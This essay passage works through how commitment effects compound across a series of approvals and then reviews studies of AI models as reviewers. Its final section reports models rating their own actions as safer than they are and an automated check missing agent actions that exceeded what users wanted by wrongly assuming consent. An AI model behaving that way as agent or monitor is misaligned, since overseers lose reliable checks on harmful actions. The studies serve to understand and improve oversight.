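A small commitment effect can matter a great deal if the harm requires several approvals in a row. Suppose, using invented figures, that all five amendments are harmful, and that a fresh reviewer approves each with probability 0.6 and a committed reviewer with probability 0.7. That 10-point difference on a single decision is near the bottom of the range in the older foot-in-the-door meta-analyses.

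- With fresh reviewers, all five pass 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of the time.
- With a committed reviewer, all five pass 0.7⁵ = 16.8% of the time.

The chance that the whole series passes has more than doubled. The first figure requires a new person for every amendment.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the five decisions are independent, meaning that the answer to one amendment does not help predict the answer to another. In practice, some reviewers are more lenient than others, and an error in the file could mislead everyone who reads it. The table keeps the average approval rates at 60% and 70% but changes how the decisions are related.

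| Assumption | All five pass at an average of 60% | All five pass at an average of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions are independent | 7.8% | 16.8% |
| One person makes all five decisions, and half of reviewers are 20 points more lenient than average and half 20 points stricter | 16.9% | 31.1% |
| The answer is always the same for all five | 60% | 70% |

The second row is higher than the first because lenient reviewers often approve the whole series. When the average approval rate is 60%, differences in temperament raise the chance that all five amendments pass to 16.9%, almost the same as the 16.8% for a committed reviewer whose decisions are independent. A company that knew only how often all five passed could not tell whether temperament or commitment was the cause.

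If 0.7 were the probability of approving an amendment among managers who had approved all the earlier ones, multiplying the probabilities would give the right total without assuming independence. But only the more lenient managers reach the later amendments, so these probabilities would reflect the effects of selection as well as commitment.

If one harmful amendment is enough to do the damage, however, removing the commitment effect would achieve almost nothing. Assuming independent decisions, at least one of the five passes 99.0% of the time with fresh reviewers and 99.8% of the time with a committed reviewer. The company would need reviewers who recognise harmful amendments far more often.

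### When the reviewer is an AI model

A company might ask an AI model to review the amendments instead. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran Staw's two-division task 2,000 times with OpenAI's o4-mini. The table shows how much of the $20 million the model gave, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

| Results of the first investment | Model had chosen the division | Predecessor had chosen it |
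|---|---|---|
| Bad | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |
| Good | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |

The model based its funding on the divisions' results and gave slightly less to a failing division if it had chosen that division itself, whereas Staw found that people gave more. One reason may be that Barkett and colleagues told the model its job depended on sound judgement in the runs where it had made the first choice, but not in the others.

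The model behaved differently in other set-ups. When two copies discussed the decision as equals, they escalated 99.2% of the time, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other advised. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, and it gave that division 69% of the money on average. But the executive owned stock options tied to the division, and the study did not test an executive who had nothing to gain. The result may show only that the model played a self-interested character convincingly.

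Tests of other models have had mixed results. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B under any condition, compared with an effect of about 35 points in people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game that tests whether players persist with a goal they should abandon. GPT-5 persisted more than people did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like them.

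A model's earlier answers can also influence its later ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that a "yes" or "no" earlier in a conversation shifted a model's answer to a different question, even without an instruction to be consistent. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that models were more likely to adopt a position presented as their own earlier judgement, though the effect was much weaker in newer models. A company can avoid this more easily with a model than with a manager, because it can start a new conversation that contains the full file but none of the model's earlier verdicts.

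Starting a new conversation for the review may not be enough if the same model is both agent and reviewer. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judged actions to be safer and more correct when they believed the actions were their own. The effect was strongest for actions they had just generated. A company would therefore do better to use a different model as the reviewer.

An AI reviewer can also give too much weight to a person's earlier approvals. In a test by Anthropic, an earlier version of its automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action before. An AI reviewer brought in for the fifth amendment could make the same mistake by treating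 the manager's four approvals as permission to delete the lists.
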